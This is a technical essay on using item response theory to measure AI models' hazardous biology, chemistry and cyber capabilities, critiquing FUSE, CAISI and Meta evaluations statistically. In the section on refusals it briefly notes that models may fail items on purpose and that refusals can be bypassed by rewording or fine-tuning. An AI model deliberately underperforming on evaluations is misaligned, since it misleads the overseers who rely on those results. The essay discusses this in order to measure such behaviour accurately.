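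Linking two versions of a test through the AI systems that took both requires enough shared systems. Costa examined two versions of METR's measure of how long a task AI agents can complete. Seven systems had results on both. On a logarithmic scale, a difference of one unit between systems on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 units on the new one (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39), so adding a constant to the old results would not have made them comparable. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% change in the unit would take about 31 shared systems, or 23 for a similar link between MMLU and MMLU-Pro.

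Old models also can't calibrate items that they all fail, and a tester renewing a hazard bank will often want harder items. The calibration models therefore have to get stronger as the items get harder. A tester could add the strongest downloadable models each year and keep enough of the earlier ones to connect the old and new scales.

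## Whether the items measure one ability

Anchor items can keep a scale steady from one generation of models to the next, but they can't show that one scale is enough. Premise 4 was that a model has a single ability, θ, and that its answers are independent once θ is given:

P(passes i and j | θ) = P_i(θ) · P_j(θ)

Suppose a test has 20 Rasch items of difficulty 0, ten on recalling published facts and ten on working out why an experiment failed. A model with an ability of 1.5 at recall and −1.5 at troubleshooting passes about eight of the recall items and two of the troubleshooting items. Its estimated ability is 0, with a standard error of 0.45, the same as for a model with an ability of 0 at both. If the danger threshold depends on troubleshooting, the estimate is 1.5 logits too high, and adding more items of the same two kinds won't correct it. An adaptive test could make the error larger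 if the recall items are steeper, because it will mostly pick those and the estimate will move towards 1.5.

Separate scores would show the difference, and FUSE reports biology and chemistry separately. But each score then comes from fewer items, and in this example each would have a standard error of about 0.82.

In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six possible structures for the abilities behind a public leaderboard, using more than 4,000 models and six benchmarks. They preferred a structure in which each item depends on one general ability and one specific to its benchmark. If that is right, two models can have the same score on every benchmark and still differ in their underlying abilities. Ranking the models by general ability alone kept the broad order of the leaderboard, but only one model in the top 1% stayed there. Hazard testers mostly care about models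 near the top, where the choice of structure seems to matter most.

### Items that share a passage, a protocol or a machine

Exam designers call a group of items about the same material a testlet. *A Novel and Highly Effective Bayesian Sampling Algorithm* explains that testlets save time because nobody has to read a long passage to answer one question. Hazard testers have the same reason to ask several questions about one laboratory protocol, or to set several goals on one virtual machine. But a model that misreads the protocol, or can't start a program on the machine, may fail the whole group. *How Is Reliability Related to the Quality of Test Scores?* (1996) points out that such groups make a test multidimensional. Each protocol in effect adds a small ability that affects only the items about that protocol.

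The formula for the effective number of related calibration models also works for related items, with groups of items in place of families of models. The table shows the results for 20 matched Rasch items in five groups of four. As before, the correlation is the one that remains after allowing for ability and difficulty.

| Correlation within a group | Equivalent independent items | Correct standard error | Reported standard error |
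|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 12.5 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| 0.8 | 5.9 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.89 | 0.45 |

In the last row, the model passes or fails each group as a whole, so the test contains only five separate results. A developer that again clears models whose estimates are at least 0.74 logits below the danger threshold would clear a model exactly at the threshold 19% of the time, compared with 6% for 20 independent items.

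The effect of grouping varies widely between benchmarks. Miller compared the usual standard error on three benchmarks with one that accounts for grouping. On DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the adjusted standard error was 3.05 times the usual one, so the questions gave only as much information as about 1,000 independent ones. On MGSM, which poses each of 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, the ratio was 1.88. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 1.10. These ratios are for percentage scores, and part of the similarity within a group comes from some passages being harder than others. An item response model already accounts for difficulty, so its usual standard errors are probably too small by a somewhat lower ratio.

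Educational tests have the same problem. Sireci, Thissen and Wainer (1991), in *On the Reliability of Testlet-Based Tests IRT*, found that the usual figures substantially overstated the reliability of two reading tests, each built from four testlets. Yao (2019), in *Item Selection Methods for Computer Adaptive Testing With Passages*, simulated adaptive tests with 2,000 test-takers and a bank of 100 listening items, most of them in pairs that shared a passage. Scoring that ignored the pairs overstated the precision of the ability estimates. The worst method chose whole passages by adding up the information from their items as if the items were independent. A cyber tester might well do the same, because it is tempting to use every item on a virtual machine once it is running.

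Some evidence suggests that dependence between items is rare on ordinary benchmarks. Li and colleagues subtracted each model's predicted chance of passing an item from its actual result and checked whether these residuals correlated between items. On HellaSwag the average correlation was 0.004, and only about 1% of item pairs exceeded 0.20. But an average over all pairs can be close to zero even if every item depends heavily on a few others. In a bank of 100 items in 25 groups of four, for example, only 3% of pairs share a group. Hardy and colleagues, who studied several benchmarks together, found pairs of items that remained related under every structure they tried.

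A hazard tester usually knows which items share a protocol, so it makes sense to look at those pairs directly. Yao's best method gave every passage its own ability, but the item parameters came from 5,000 real test-takers. With a dozen calibration models, treating each group as one graded item, scored from 0 to 4, is more practical. This loses some detail about which questions the model passed, but one misreading no longer counts as four failures in the standard error.

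Adding more questions about an existing protocol can still be worthwhile if they take little work to write. If questions on one protocol correlate at 0.5, four of them give as much information as 1.6 independent items, so the last three together add about as much as 0.6 of an independent item.

### What a score on hazard items follows

Ai2 designed BenchMIRT, its analysis of 100 models, to find dimensions that many items share. Six of the 16 benchmarks test general reasoning and ten belong to a safety suite, but Ai2 didn't give the software these labels. Using only the models' answers, the software found two main dimensions, which matched general reasoning and safety. The same two appeared each time Ai2 repeated the analysis.

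WMDP belongs to the safety suite, but its scores correlated more strongly with general reasoning (−0.89) than with safety (0.21, not statistically significant). The correlation with general reasoning is negative because the suite gives models credit for refusing or failing to provide the dangerous knowledge. Counting correct answers instead would make it 0.89, not far from the 0.97 for MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

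A precise ability estimate from items like these could therefore mostly measure general ability. A correlation of 0.89 means that general reasoning accounts for about 79% of the variance in WMDP scores between models. The remaining 21% includes noise and any knowledge of biology, chemistry or hacking beyond what a model's general ability would predict. A developer who filters virology out of the training data is trying to reduce this extra knowledge. Selecting the steepest items could make the test less sensitive to it, because those items probably follow general ability most closely.

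A short test may therefore add little information beyond a model's MMLU-Pro score. Hazard scores can still be informative, since a model with more general ability may well be more dangerous.

Like the rank correlations of short tests, this correlation depends on how much the models differ, and Ai2's open models varied widely in general ability. If their general ability varied a third as much and nothing else changed, the correlation would fall to about 0.55. So among a few similar frontier models, specialist knowledge could account for most of the differences. Ai2 also cautions that the dimensions depend on the benchmarks in the analysis. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, for instance, needed three factors for its eight benchmarks. Ai2's set contains no detailed virology tests, so its analysis was unlikely to find a separate virology ability.

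Subject labels may not be a good guide to the dimensions either. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* used factor analysis to look for groups of MMLU-Pro items that models tend to pass or fail together. The four main factors seemed to reflect kinds of thinking, such as multi-step calculation, recall and judgement about cases, more than subjects such as physics or psychology. On a bAbI task meant to test deduction, the items clustered by their correct answer. All 240 items with the answer "sheep" fell into one cluster, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" fell into another. Models apparently differed in which animals they tended to name, so part of the score did not reflect deduction.

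### Average success or latent ability

Researchers disagree about whether to report a latent ability or average success, the share of a defined set of tasks that a model can do. *Position* presents these as two theories of capability. A higher average-success score means that the model succeeds on more of those tasks, while a higher ability score means that it has more of an unobserved trait that the formula uses to explain its answers. Two models can therefore have equal accuracy but different abilities without either measure being wrong.

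The paper compares average accuracy with item response estimates of ability for seven open models on eight language tasks, with several wordings of each question. The two methods ranked the models mostly the same way, and the item response estimates used fewer questions to separate some models that the averages could not. But one model had the same accuracy on two tasks and a lower estimated ability on one of them, because that task had easier questions. A reader who treated both accuracy and estimated ability as "capability" could therefore conclude either that the model was equally good at the two tasks or that it was not.

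The case for using average success is strong when experts have listed the tasks that matter. If a threat model, a description of how someone could cause harm and the steps it would take, contains 40 tasks and an AI model can do 24 of them, the 60% score is meaningful without assuming that the tasks measure a single trait. Average success also gives each task the weight the experts intended. Weighting by discrimination gives more credit for tasks that better separate the calibration models, but how well a task separates models has no obvious connection to how much harm it enables.

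The argument for using latent ability is that hazard items are usually proxies rather than such a list, and the mix of easy and hard items depends partly on what the experts happened to think of. With a good calibration, the ability estimate doesn't depend on that mix. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, ability also agreed better than accuracy with results on other benchmarks, but that check is hard to repeat for safety tests. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* calls it ill-posed for them because different safety benchmarks target different kinds of harm.

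*Position* considers two objections to this theorising. Some people use benchmarks as quick engineering tools and only need a number that is easy to compute. Others care only about whether a score predicts real-world outcomes. *Position* replies that even a quick score involves assumptions about which differences matter, and that failed predictions are easier to understand when the score has a clear meaning. It recommends checking whether the conclusion stays the same under other theories. This is easy for a hazard test, because the tester can calculate both a percentage score and an ability estimate from the same answers. If the percentage puts a model above the experts' reference score and the ability estimate puts it below, the tester should find out which items cause the disagreement before anyone relies on either figure.

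### Keeping every step of the threat in the test

Suppose a threat model has five steps and a bank has eight items for each, all matched in difficulty to the new model's ability. The items for four of the steps have a discrimination of 1.5. The items for the fifth have 0.5, perhaps because that step takes specialist knowledge that doesn't follow general ability. A tester who picks the ten most informative items will take none from the fifth step.

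Low discrimination is a poor reason to drop an item in a case like this. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that an item may correlate weakly with the total score because the test measures several abilities, not because the item is invalid. The tester can't tell which explanation is right from the statistics alone, so an expert has to read the item.

A content quota prevents the omission by fixing a minimum number of items for each step. In the example, picking the ten best items gives a standard error of 0.42, and requiring two from every step raises it to 0.46. Adding two items with discrimination 1.5 would offset the increase. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* also used quotas, one for each benchmark, but didn't measure how much they raised the standard error.

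Quotas ensure that a model attempts every step, but they have little effect on how much each step counts toward the estimate. Because the two-parameter formula weights passes by discrimination, the two fifth-step items make up 20% of the test but only 8% of the total weight. A model that fails both gets an estimate only about 0.2 logits lower than one that passes both. The tester therefore has to report results for each step separately, but two items are too few for that, because a model with an even chance of passing each one fails both a quarter of the time.

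Average success can hide a weakness on one step of an attack. A model that passes 90% of items on four steps and 10% on the fifth averages 74%, the same as a model that passes 74% on every step. If the attack needs all five steps and success at each is independent of the others, the first model completes it about 7% of the time and the second about 22%.

*Position* describes a family of formulas, called cognitive diagnostic models, that can require every skill. In one version,

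P(pass) = 1 − s if the model has all the skills the item needs, and g if it lacks any

where s is the chance of a slip and g the chance of a lucky guess. This fits a threat with several necessary steps better than one θ does, because strength in one skill can't make up for the lack of another. But experts have to decide which skills each item needs, and the results depend on their decisions. In the paper's experiment, adding world knowledge as a separate skill markedly raised the models' estimated social reasoning, although their answers hadn't changed.

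### Wrong answer keys

A wrong answer key lowers a model's estimated ability most when the model is strong and the test is short. The table assumes Rasch items of equal difficulty, one of which the model always fails because the item's answer key is wrong.

| Number of items | Error for a model at the items' level | Error for a model three logits above |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.20 | −1.21 |
| 20 | −0.10 | −0.75 |
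| 100 | −0.02 | −0.19 |

Failing an item that should be trivial is strong evidence against high ability, so one error in the answer key can hide much of a very capable model's lead.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used item response theory to find such keys. They collected answers from 114 models to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, and added a ceiling, d, to the three-parameter formula:

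P(pass) = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Normally d is 1, because a strong enough model should almost always pass. Land and Bikel fitted each item twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0, and compared how well each version fit the answers. If the version with d at 0 fits better, stronger models are less likely to give the official answer, which suggests that the answer key is wrong.

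This method flagged 874 items. Among the 200 with the highest scores, excluding items with no clear answer, 95% had wrong keys. Of all the flagged items, 81% were either wrong or had no clear answer, compared with 3% of the rest. A strong AI model judged which keys were wrong, since nobody could check 20,000 items by hand. Many errors came from mechanical labelling rules, such as marking a response correct because it met a format requirement. Others came from older datasets that benchmark builders had copied without checking.

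The method is less reliable with fewer models. Land and Bikel repeated the analysis with smaller panels that kept the full range of ability, and looked at the 100 most suspicious items each time. The share with wrong keys was 98% with all 114 models, 90% with 29, 85% with 15 and 71% with seven. With seven models, counting how many models disagreed with the key worked slightly better, at 75%. These items were the clearest cases out of nearly 21,000, and a bank of 100 items may contain only a few errors, so a hazard tester should expect more false alarms.

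The method could wrongly flag some of the most valuable items. Land and Bikel note that it fails when weak models guess at random and strong ones choose the same plausible wrong answer. A good virology item may produce this pattern, with a textbook answer that is wrong and a right answer that only people with laboratory experience know. Deleting every flagged item would then remove the questions that best test for rare expertise. The method's accuracy on such items is also unknown, because Land and Bikel had no experts to check the graduate-level science questions in GPQA and assumed that the answer keys were right. Flagged items should go to an expert for review.

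A model that keeps giving official answers that other strong models reject may have seen the answer key. Land and Bikel found one model that agreed with the suspected wrong keys 78% of the time on one group of benchmarks, compared with 38% for similar models. They treat this as a reason to look for leaked test data rather than proof of a leak, since a model could also have learned the same bad labelling habits elsewhere.

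### Refusals scored as failures

The WMDP scores in BenchMIRT count a refusal as a wrong answer. This is reasonable for measuring what the model will tell an ordinary user. But a refusal is weak evidence of what the model knows, because a user might get past it by rewording the request, or remove it with further training if the weights are public.

Suppose a model takes 40 Rasch items of difficulty 0, passes 18, answers 12 wrongly and refuses ten.

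| How the tester counts refusals | Passes | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 18 of 40 | −0.20 |
| Not at all | 18 of 30 | 0.41 |
| As passes | 28 of 40 | 0.85 |

If the danger threshold is 0.5, the first method's estimate of the model's ability is 0.70 logits below it. With 40 items, that is far enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the model is below the threshold. The second method's estimate is just below the threshold, and the third's is above it.

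Leaving refusals out is fair only if the model would have done as well on the refused items as its ability predicts. It may refuse mostly the items closest to real weapons work, where its knowledge could be better or worse than elsewhere. Counting refusals as passes gives a cautious upper limit on its ability. A better solution is to test a version of the model that the developer hasn't trained to refuse. Some models may also fail items on purpose without openly refusing, and unusual answer patterns can help flag this.

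Refusals distort the calibration too. Suppose the calibration models would pass an item half the time, but half of them refuse to answer it. The pass rate drops to 25%, and the item looks 1.1 logits harder than it is. The items that sound most dangerous then get the highest difficulties, and a new model that answers them freely gets an ability estimate that is too high. A tester can avoid this by recording refusals separately and leaving them out when estimating difficulty.

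## Item response models in biological, chemical and cyber evaluations

Evaluators already use item response models for biology, chemistry and hacking, though mostly with large or public sets of items. In FUSE, Jin and colleagues had 12 commercial AI models each answer 3,773 four-choice questions, 1,938 on biology and 1,835 on chemistry. They took the questions from two published science benchmarks and a set of Chinese college-entrance questions. The models come from four families and were released between March 2023 and August 2026.

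### Difficulty from pooled pass rates

FUSE uses the three-parameter formula with every discrimination fixed at 1 and every guessing floor at 0.25. Jin and colleagues don't estimate abilities and difficulties together. They calculate each item's difficulty directly from its pooled pass rate p, the share of the 12 models that passed it:

b = ln( (1 − p) / (p − 0.25) )

This is the difficulty at which a model with ability 0 would pass with probability p. The formula is undefined if p is 0.25 or less, or exactly 1, so they set p to 0.251 in the first case and 0.999 in the second. They then hold the difficulties fixed, find each model's most likely ability, and shift the scale so that the average ability is zero.

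With 12 models, the method can produce only ten different difficulties.

| Models that passed | 0–3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 6.62 | 2.08 | 1.25 | 0.69 | 0.22 | −0.22 | −0.69 | −1.25 | −2.08 | −6.62 |

A question that three models passed gets the same difficulty as one that nobody passed, so the scale can't distinguish between the hardest items. The difficulties also have a wide gap between −2.08 and −6.62, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's chemistry ability, −4.09, probably falls inside it. If so, most of the information about that model comes from questions that all 12 models passed, and their difficulty depends on the choice of 0.999. With 0.99, those questions would have had a difficulty of −4.30 instead of −6.62. The difference of 5.3 logits between the weakest and strongest models in chemistry therefore depends partly on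 an arbitrary setting, although their order doesn't.

The shortcut also pulls the difficulty estimates closer together, because it treats all 12 models as equally able. Suppose half the models have an ability of −2 and half have 2, and an item's true difficulty is 2. The average pass rate is 44%, and the formula converts this to a difficulty of 1.05.

Jin and colleagues fixed the discriminations because 12 models are far too few to estimate 3,773 of them. That was sensible, since 12 is below the usual minimum for even a rough Rasch calibration. As a result, FUSE can't test the half of premise 1 that says some items discriminate much more sharply than others. The other half, that items matched to a model's ability give more information, follows from the formula. GPT-5.5's biology ability estimate has a standard error of 0.139, which corresponds to an average of about 0.027 units of information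 per question. A perfectly matched four-choice question gives about 0.15, so about 335 of them would be as precise as all 1,938 questions, if a tester could find that many at GPT-5.5's level.

### What the calibration checks can show

To check premise 2, Jin and colleagues left out one model at a time, recalculated the difficulties from the other 11, and compared the new ranking with the original. The rank correlation was 0.99 for biology and 1.00 for chemistry.

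This check is weaker than it looks because, when every model takes the same items and all discriminations are equal, the ranking depends almost entirely on how many questions each model passed. Even poor difficulty estimates would give nearly the same order. Leaving out one Claude model also keeps three others in the calibration, so the check wouldn't detect a quirk shared by that family. Comparing the difficulty estimates with a whole family left out each time would give more information about the items.

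In a second, more useful check, Jin and colleagues calculated how much uncertainty random error in the pass rates adds to the ability estimates. The median was 0.03 to 0.04 logits, which is small compared with the usual standard errors of 0.09 to 0.16. Errors in the difficulty estimates for individual questions largely average out over more than 1,800 questions, except for any that arise because related models fail the same questions.

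Jin and colleagues did not test premise 3. Their pass rates pool models released over 41 months, and they did not compare item difficulties between the older and newer models. With six models in each half, that comparison would have detected only a very large change. They also didn't check whether the questions had appeared in training data. They plan to rotate the bank and keep some anchor items so that abilities stay on one scale, but they have tried this linking only on synthetic data with two waves of testing. Such a trial can show that the calculation works, but not that real anchors stay equally hard for later models.

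### Equal totals and the guessing floor

Jin and colleagues write that two models with the same total score get different ability estimates if they pass different items, because the items differ in difficulty. Their formula does give different estimates, but differences in difficulty alone don't explain why. Items also differ in difficulty in the Rasch model, where equal totals on the same items always give equal estimates.

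The guessing floor changes this. The ability estimate becomes the θ at which

Σ wᵢ (xᵢ − Pᵢ(θ)) = 0, with wᵢ = (Pᵢ − c) / ( (1 − c) Pᵢ )

If a model either knows an answer or guesses, the weight w is the probability that a pass came from knowledge. For a model with ability 0, w is 0.97 on an item with difficulty −2 and 0.35 on one with difficulty 2. A pass on a hard item counts for less because it is more likely to be a lucky guess.

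Suppose a test has ten items with difficulty −2 and ten with difficulty 2, and two models each pass 12. The model that passes all ten easy items and two hard ones gets an ability estimate of 0.28, while the model that passes seven easy items and five hard ones gets −1.43. Without the guessing floor, both would get about 0.91.

The model that passed more hard items gets the lower ability estimate, which is probably the opposite of what most readers would expect. This could be a drawback in a hazard test, because a model with rare laboratory knowledge and some gaps in the basics would look like a lucky guesser.

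In FUSE, ranking models by ability instead of percentage correct makes almost no difference. The two rankings agree perfectly in chemistry and correlate at 0.986 in biology, where two pairs of neighbouring models swap places. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 78.4% of the biology questions and Claude Opus 4 passed 78.2%, but their abilities are −0.37 and −0.29. The differences in percentage and ability are both within the error. Percentages also have standard errors, though Jin and colleagues give the standard error as one reason to prefer abilities. By Miller's formula, GPT-5.5's 88.2% in biology has a standard error of about 0.7 points.

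### How much of the bank concerns hazards

Only 304 of the 3,773 questions are classed as hazard-specific. The rest cover general biology and chemistry that a person would need to know first. Even the 304 are mostly about safety, with 169 covering biosafety or chemical safety and 108 covering toxicology. Only 39 of the 304 come from the biology half. If all 39 matched a model's ability perfectly, they would give a standard error of 0.41 logits, compared with 0.09 to 0.14 for the full biology test. The small published errors therefore apply to estimates of general biology knowledge.

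Jin and colleagues compared the models' accuracy on the 304 questions with their accuracy on the whole bank. The two rankings correlate at 0.93, but a different model ranks first in each.

| AI model | All 3,773 questions | 304 hazard questions | 138 most specific questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.0% | 78.0% | 71.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 82.2% | 75.7% | 67.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.0% | 78.6% | 73.9% |
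| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.6% | 79.3% | 78.3% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro answers four more of the 304 hazard questions correctly than GPT-5.5, a lead of 1.3 points. Jin and colleagues put the standard error of a score on that subset at 2.6 points, so the new order could easily be due to chance.

The change in the gap is a little harder to dismiss. GPT-5.5 beats DeepSeek V4 Pro by 5.2 points across all the chemistry questions, and most of the hazard questions are chemistry. The gap on the hazard questions differs from this by 6.5 points, about twice the standard error of that difference if the two models' answers are independent. But 12 models make 66 pairs, and a few will show a change of that size by luck. The comparison is a fair first test of premise 4, and its result is consistent with a separate ability on hazard questions but doesn't establish one.

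Eleven of the 12 models did worse on the hazard questions, by up to 7.3 points. Jin and colleagues conclude that general science scores overstate hazardous knowledge. Refusals could also contribute to the gap, because FUSE counts empty or unreadable replies as wrong. They could help explain why Claude Opus 4.8 scores 1.14 logits below the older Opus 4.5 in biology, a difference of more than seven standard errors. Separate counts of empty replies to the knowledge questions would help show whether refusals lowered these scores.

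FUSE also has 75 public multiple-choice questions on hacking. The three models that took them each answered at least 98.7% correctly, too many for a useful ability estimate, so Jin and colleagues reported percentages instead.

### One scale for 35 models

Agent tasks are less prone to ceiling effects. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses them, along with benchmarks in other fields, to compare Chinese and American models. For an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro released in May, CAISI (2026) fitted one ability scale to 35 models and 16 benchmarks in five domains, including cyber. Its July report, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), has an overall scale and a separate one for cyber tasks.

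CAISI fits the Rasch formula to the results on individual tasks. It says it chose the formula because it is simple and predicts well, but it publishes no figures on the predictions. For the May scale, it gave equal weight to each domain and to each benchmark within a domain. Otherwise a benchmark with hundreds of tasks would largely determine the result. The weights are a judgement about which fields matter, much like the weights experts would give the steps of a threat model.

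CAISI reports ability in points, like chess ratings. A difference of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task, so one logit is 400/ln 10, or about 174 points. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, give or take 28, and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap is 2.65 logits, which gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds of solving a given task. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 20% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would have a 78% chance.

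The Rasch model suits the cyber scale because the AI models didn't all take the same tests. The scale combines results from two current benchmarks, ExploitBench and CTF-Archive, with older results from Cybench and CVE-Bench. AI models that took both old and new tasks make it possible to compare the rest, provided that the difficulty of the old tasks hasn't changed. All the cyber benchmarks that CAISI describes as current are public, so some tasks could have leaked into training data.

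CAISI took some precautions that bear on premise 3. It used the same kind of agent, controlled the computing budgets, and tested the American models with their system-level safeguards off, which reduces refusals. It also included some non-public benchmarks in other fields. By the developer's results, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable as models released two months earlier. CAISI put it about eight months behind, citing weaker results on two non-public benchmarks and on CTF-Archive. Leaked public items could produce such a discrepancy, but so could a developer's choice of favourable benchmarks. Calibrating separately on older and newer models would test for drift more directly, but neither report does this. The overall scale used 16 benchmarks in May and 15 in July, so 800 points may not represent exactly the same ability in both.

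*Domain-specific ECI*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, describes another cyber scale, which combines about fifteen benchmarks, mostly on building exploits. Epoch AI estimated a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark instead of each task. These estimates lack the detail needed to choose items or find faulty ones, but the owner of a secret test has to share only the models' total scores. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that, on this scale, the best model with downloadable weights, GLM-5.3, matches the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

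### Scores from part of a benchmark

CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on a subset of the 285 tasks in CTF-Archive, a set of hacking challenges, and used an item response model to predict its results on the rest. This gave an estimated score of 32% for the full set. tinyBenchmarks predicts full benchmark scores in much the same way.

Filling in missing results this way makes sense, especially if the missing tasks are harder or easier than average. But the prediction depends on premises 2, 3 and 4, and CAISI published neither the size of the subset nor a margin of error for the 32%. If the subset was 100 random tasks, the plain percentage would have a standard error of 4.7 points, compared with 2.8 for the full set. If CAISI used an overall ability based partly on mathematics and science, the predicted cyber score would be closer to what is usual for a model of that general level, which would partly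 hide a specific weakness or strength in hacking.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places Kimi K3 on the cyber scale using only ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 tasks, each based on a known vulnerability in Chrome's JavaScript engine. UK AISI and CAISI explain that Kimi K3's interval is wider than the other models' because their estimates came from more tasks and more kinds of hacking.

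If each task were scored pass or fail and its difficulty exactly matched the model's level, the 95% interval would extend about 106 points either side of the estimate. Real tasks don't all match a model's level, which makes the interval wider. ExploitBench also gives partial credit, which narrows the interval, by awarding up to 16 flags per task for progress towards full control of the program.

The interval can't include the error from relying on one kind of hacking. CAISI's results in the GLM-5.2 assessment suggest how large that error might be. The figures after ± are standard errors.

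| AI model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 57.2% ± 1.1 | 65.6% ± 2.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% ± 1.1 | 70.5% ± 2.7 |
| Opus 4.8 | 38.1% ± 1.1 | 48.4% ± 3.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% ± 0.9 | 39.3% ± 2.9 |

GPT-5.5 is only slightly ahead of Opus 4.8 on ExploitBench but 22 percentage points ahead on CTF-Archive. On CAISI's scale, those leads are roughly 20 and 160 points. A single cyber ability estimate doesn't describe these models well, and a tester who had run only ExploitBench would have badly underestimated GPT-5.5's lead. Kimi K3 could have a similar imbalance, in favor of either benchmark.

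Kimi K3's place in the order has some independent support. The institutes also ran it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, where it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. ExploitBench gives the same order. Kimi K3 also completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. Its ExploitBench results might not have suggested this, because it never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, on any of the 41 tasks.

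The standard errors in the table raise another question about independence. The CTF-Archive errors match Miller's formula for 285 separate tasks. The ExploitBench errors are much smaller and match the formula for about 2,000 separate results, and 16 flags on 41 vulnerabilities in three runs would give 1,968. If CAISI calculated the errors that way, they are too small for conclusions about other vulnerabilities, because an agent that gets stuck early on one vulnerability tends to miss all its later flags. The ability scale's intervals have the same problem if it treats flags or repeated runs as independent. In the Kimi K3 assessment, published about two weeks later, GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench, almost three of the table's standard errors above its earlier score. A change in the set-up may explain this, but the standard errors do not account for such changes.

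### Bootstrap intervals on small secret tests

Meta used no item response model for its coding model, Code World Model, although several of its biology tests are small and private. It calculated 95% intervals with a bootstrap, which imitates repeating the test by drawing again from the results already collected:

1. Draw as many questions as the test has, at random, so that some come up twice and others not at all.
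2. For each drawn question, draw the same number of runs from the runs on that question.
3. Average over the runs, then over the questions.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times and see how much the average varies.

The table shows the results for Code World Model. The last column is the interval that Miller's formula would give for a single run per question.

| Test | Questions | Score | Meta's interval | One run |
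|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 200 | 32.7% | ± 5.8 | ± 6.5 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 100 | 31.2% | ± 7.8 | ± 9.1 |
| Virology Capabilities Test, text only | 101 | 23.8% | ± 6.2 | ± 8.3 |
| Meta BioKnowledge Proxy, one answer | 200 | 69.5% | ± 5.5 | ± 6.4 |
| Meta BioKnowledge Proxy, several answers | 100 | 28.7% | ± 7.5 | ± 8.9 |
| Meta BioProtocol Proxy | 400 | 43.6% | ± 4.7 | ± 4.9 |

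Meta ran each text-only test often enough to collect at least 625 answers, which meant seven runs of the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. Repeating the tests narrowed the intervals by 3% to 25%, which fits the finding that extra runs help much less than extra questions. The second step counts some of the run-to-run noise twice, which probably makes the intervals slightly too wide.

The bootstrap needs none of the first three premises. It doesn't require question difficulties, other models or a formula for the chance of passing, and it estimates the average score on questions like those in the test rather than an underlying ability. It assumes that the questions are independent draws. The BioProtocol Proxy has 400 questions based on 60 protocols, and Meta resampled single questions rather than whole protocols. If questions on the same protocol had a correlation of 0.2, the test would give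 only as much information as about 190 independent questions, and the interval would be about ± 7 points. Resampling whole protocols would account for this correlation without any further modelling.

Separate intervals for each model can also mislead when models are compared. Meta concludes that Code World Model performs at or below the level of similar open models. Code World Model scored two points below Qwen3-Coder on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, but based on the two published intervals alone, its true score could be almost ten points higher. Both models answered the same questions, so Meta could get a narrower interval for the difference between them by bootstrapping the per-question differences. Meta also reports an error of zero for the human experts' scores, which can't be right for a small group.

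An item response model would have added little here because Meta tested only four models. Even under the Rasch formula, answers from four models leave a standard error of at least one logit on an item's difficulty. An item response model might add more with difficulties estimated from a larger group of models. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, favour explicit statistical models that separate the sources of variance and estimate item difficulty. The Rasch model belongs to the same broad family. But for a developer with few models and a complete set of answers, Meta's approach seems safer.

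### Adaptive tests on secret hazard items

No published adaptive test appears to use a small secret set of hazard items. FUSE gives every model the whole question bank, which is drawn from published or examination sources. CAISI built its cyber scale on public tasks and imputed a score from an incomplete run, but there is no sign that an algorithm chose the tasks. Meta has secret items but runs all of them. In the closest trial, which used the large public benchmark WMDP-Bio, adaptive selection did little better than random selection.

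*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* recommends that frontier developers and evaluators adopt these methods, which it calls a ready-made toolkit. There is a reasonable case for using them on public benchmarks like the eight it used, but it didn't test them on secret hazard items. An institute may have tried an adaptive test on secret items without publishing the results.

A tester who has already given a full secret set of items to several models could run a first trial of adaptive testing without any new runs and without showing the items to anyone new. The tester would hide most of one model's answers, let the adaptive method choose items one at a time, and compare the resulting score with the model's full score and with a score from randomly chosen items. The difficulty is that there may be too few models to calibrate the items well. Reflection AI's results on the Human Pathogen Capabilities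 Test cover 13 models, so each simulated test would have to calibrate the items on only the other 12.
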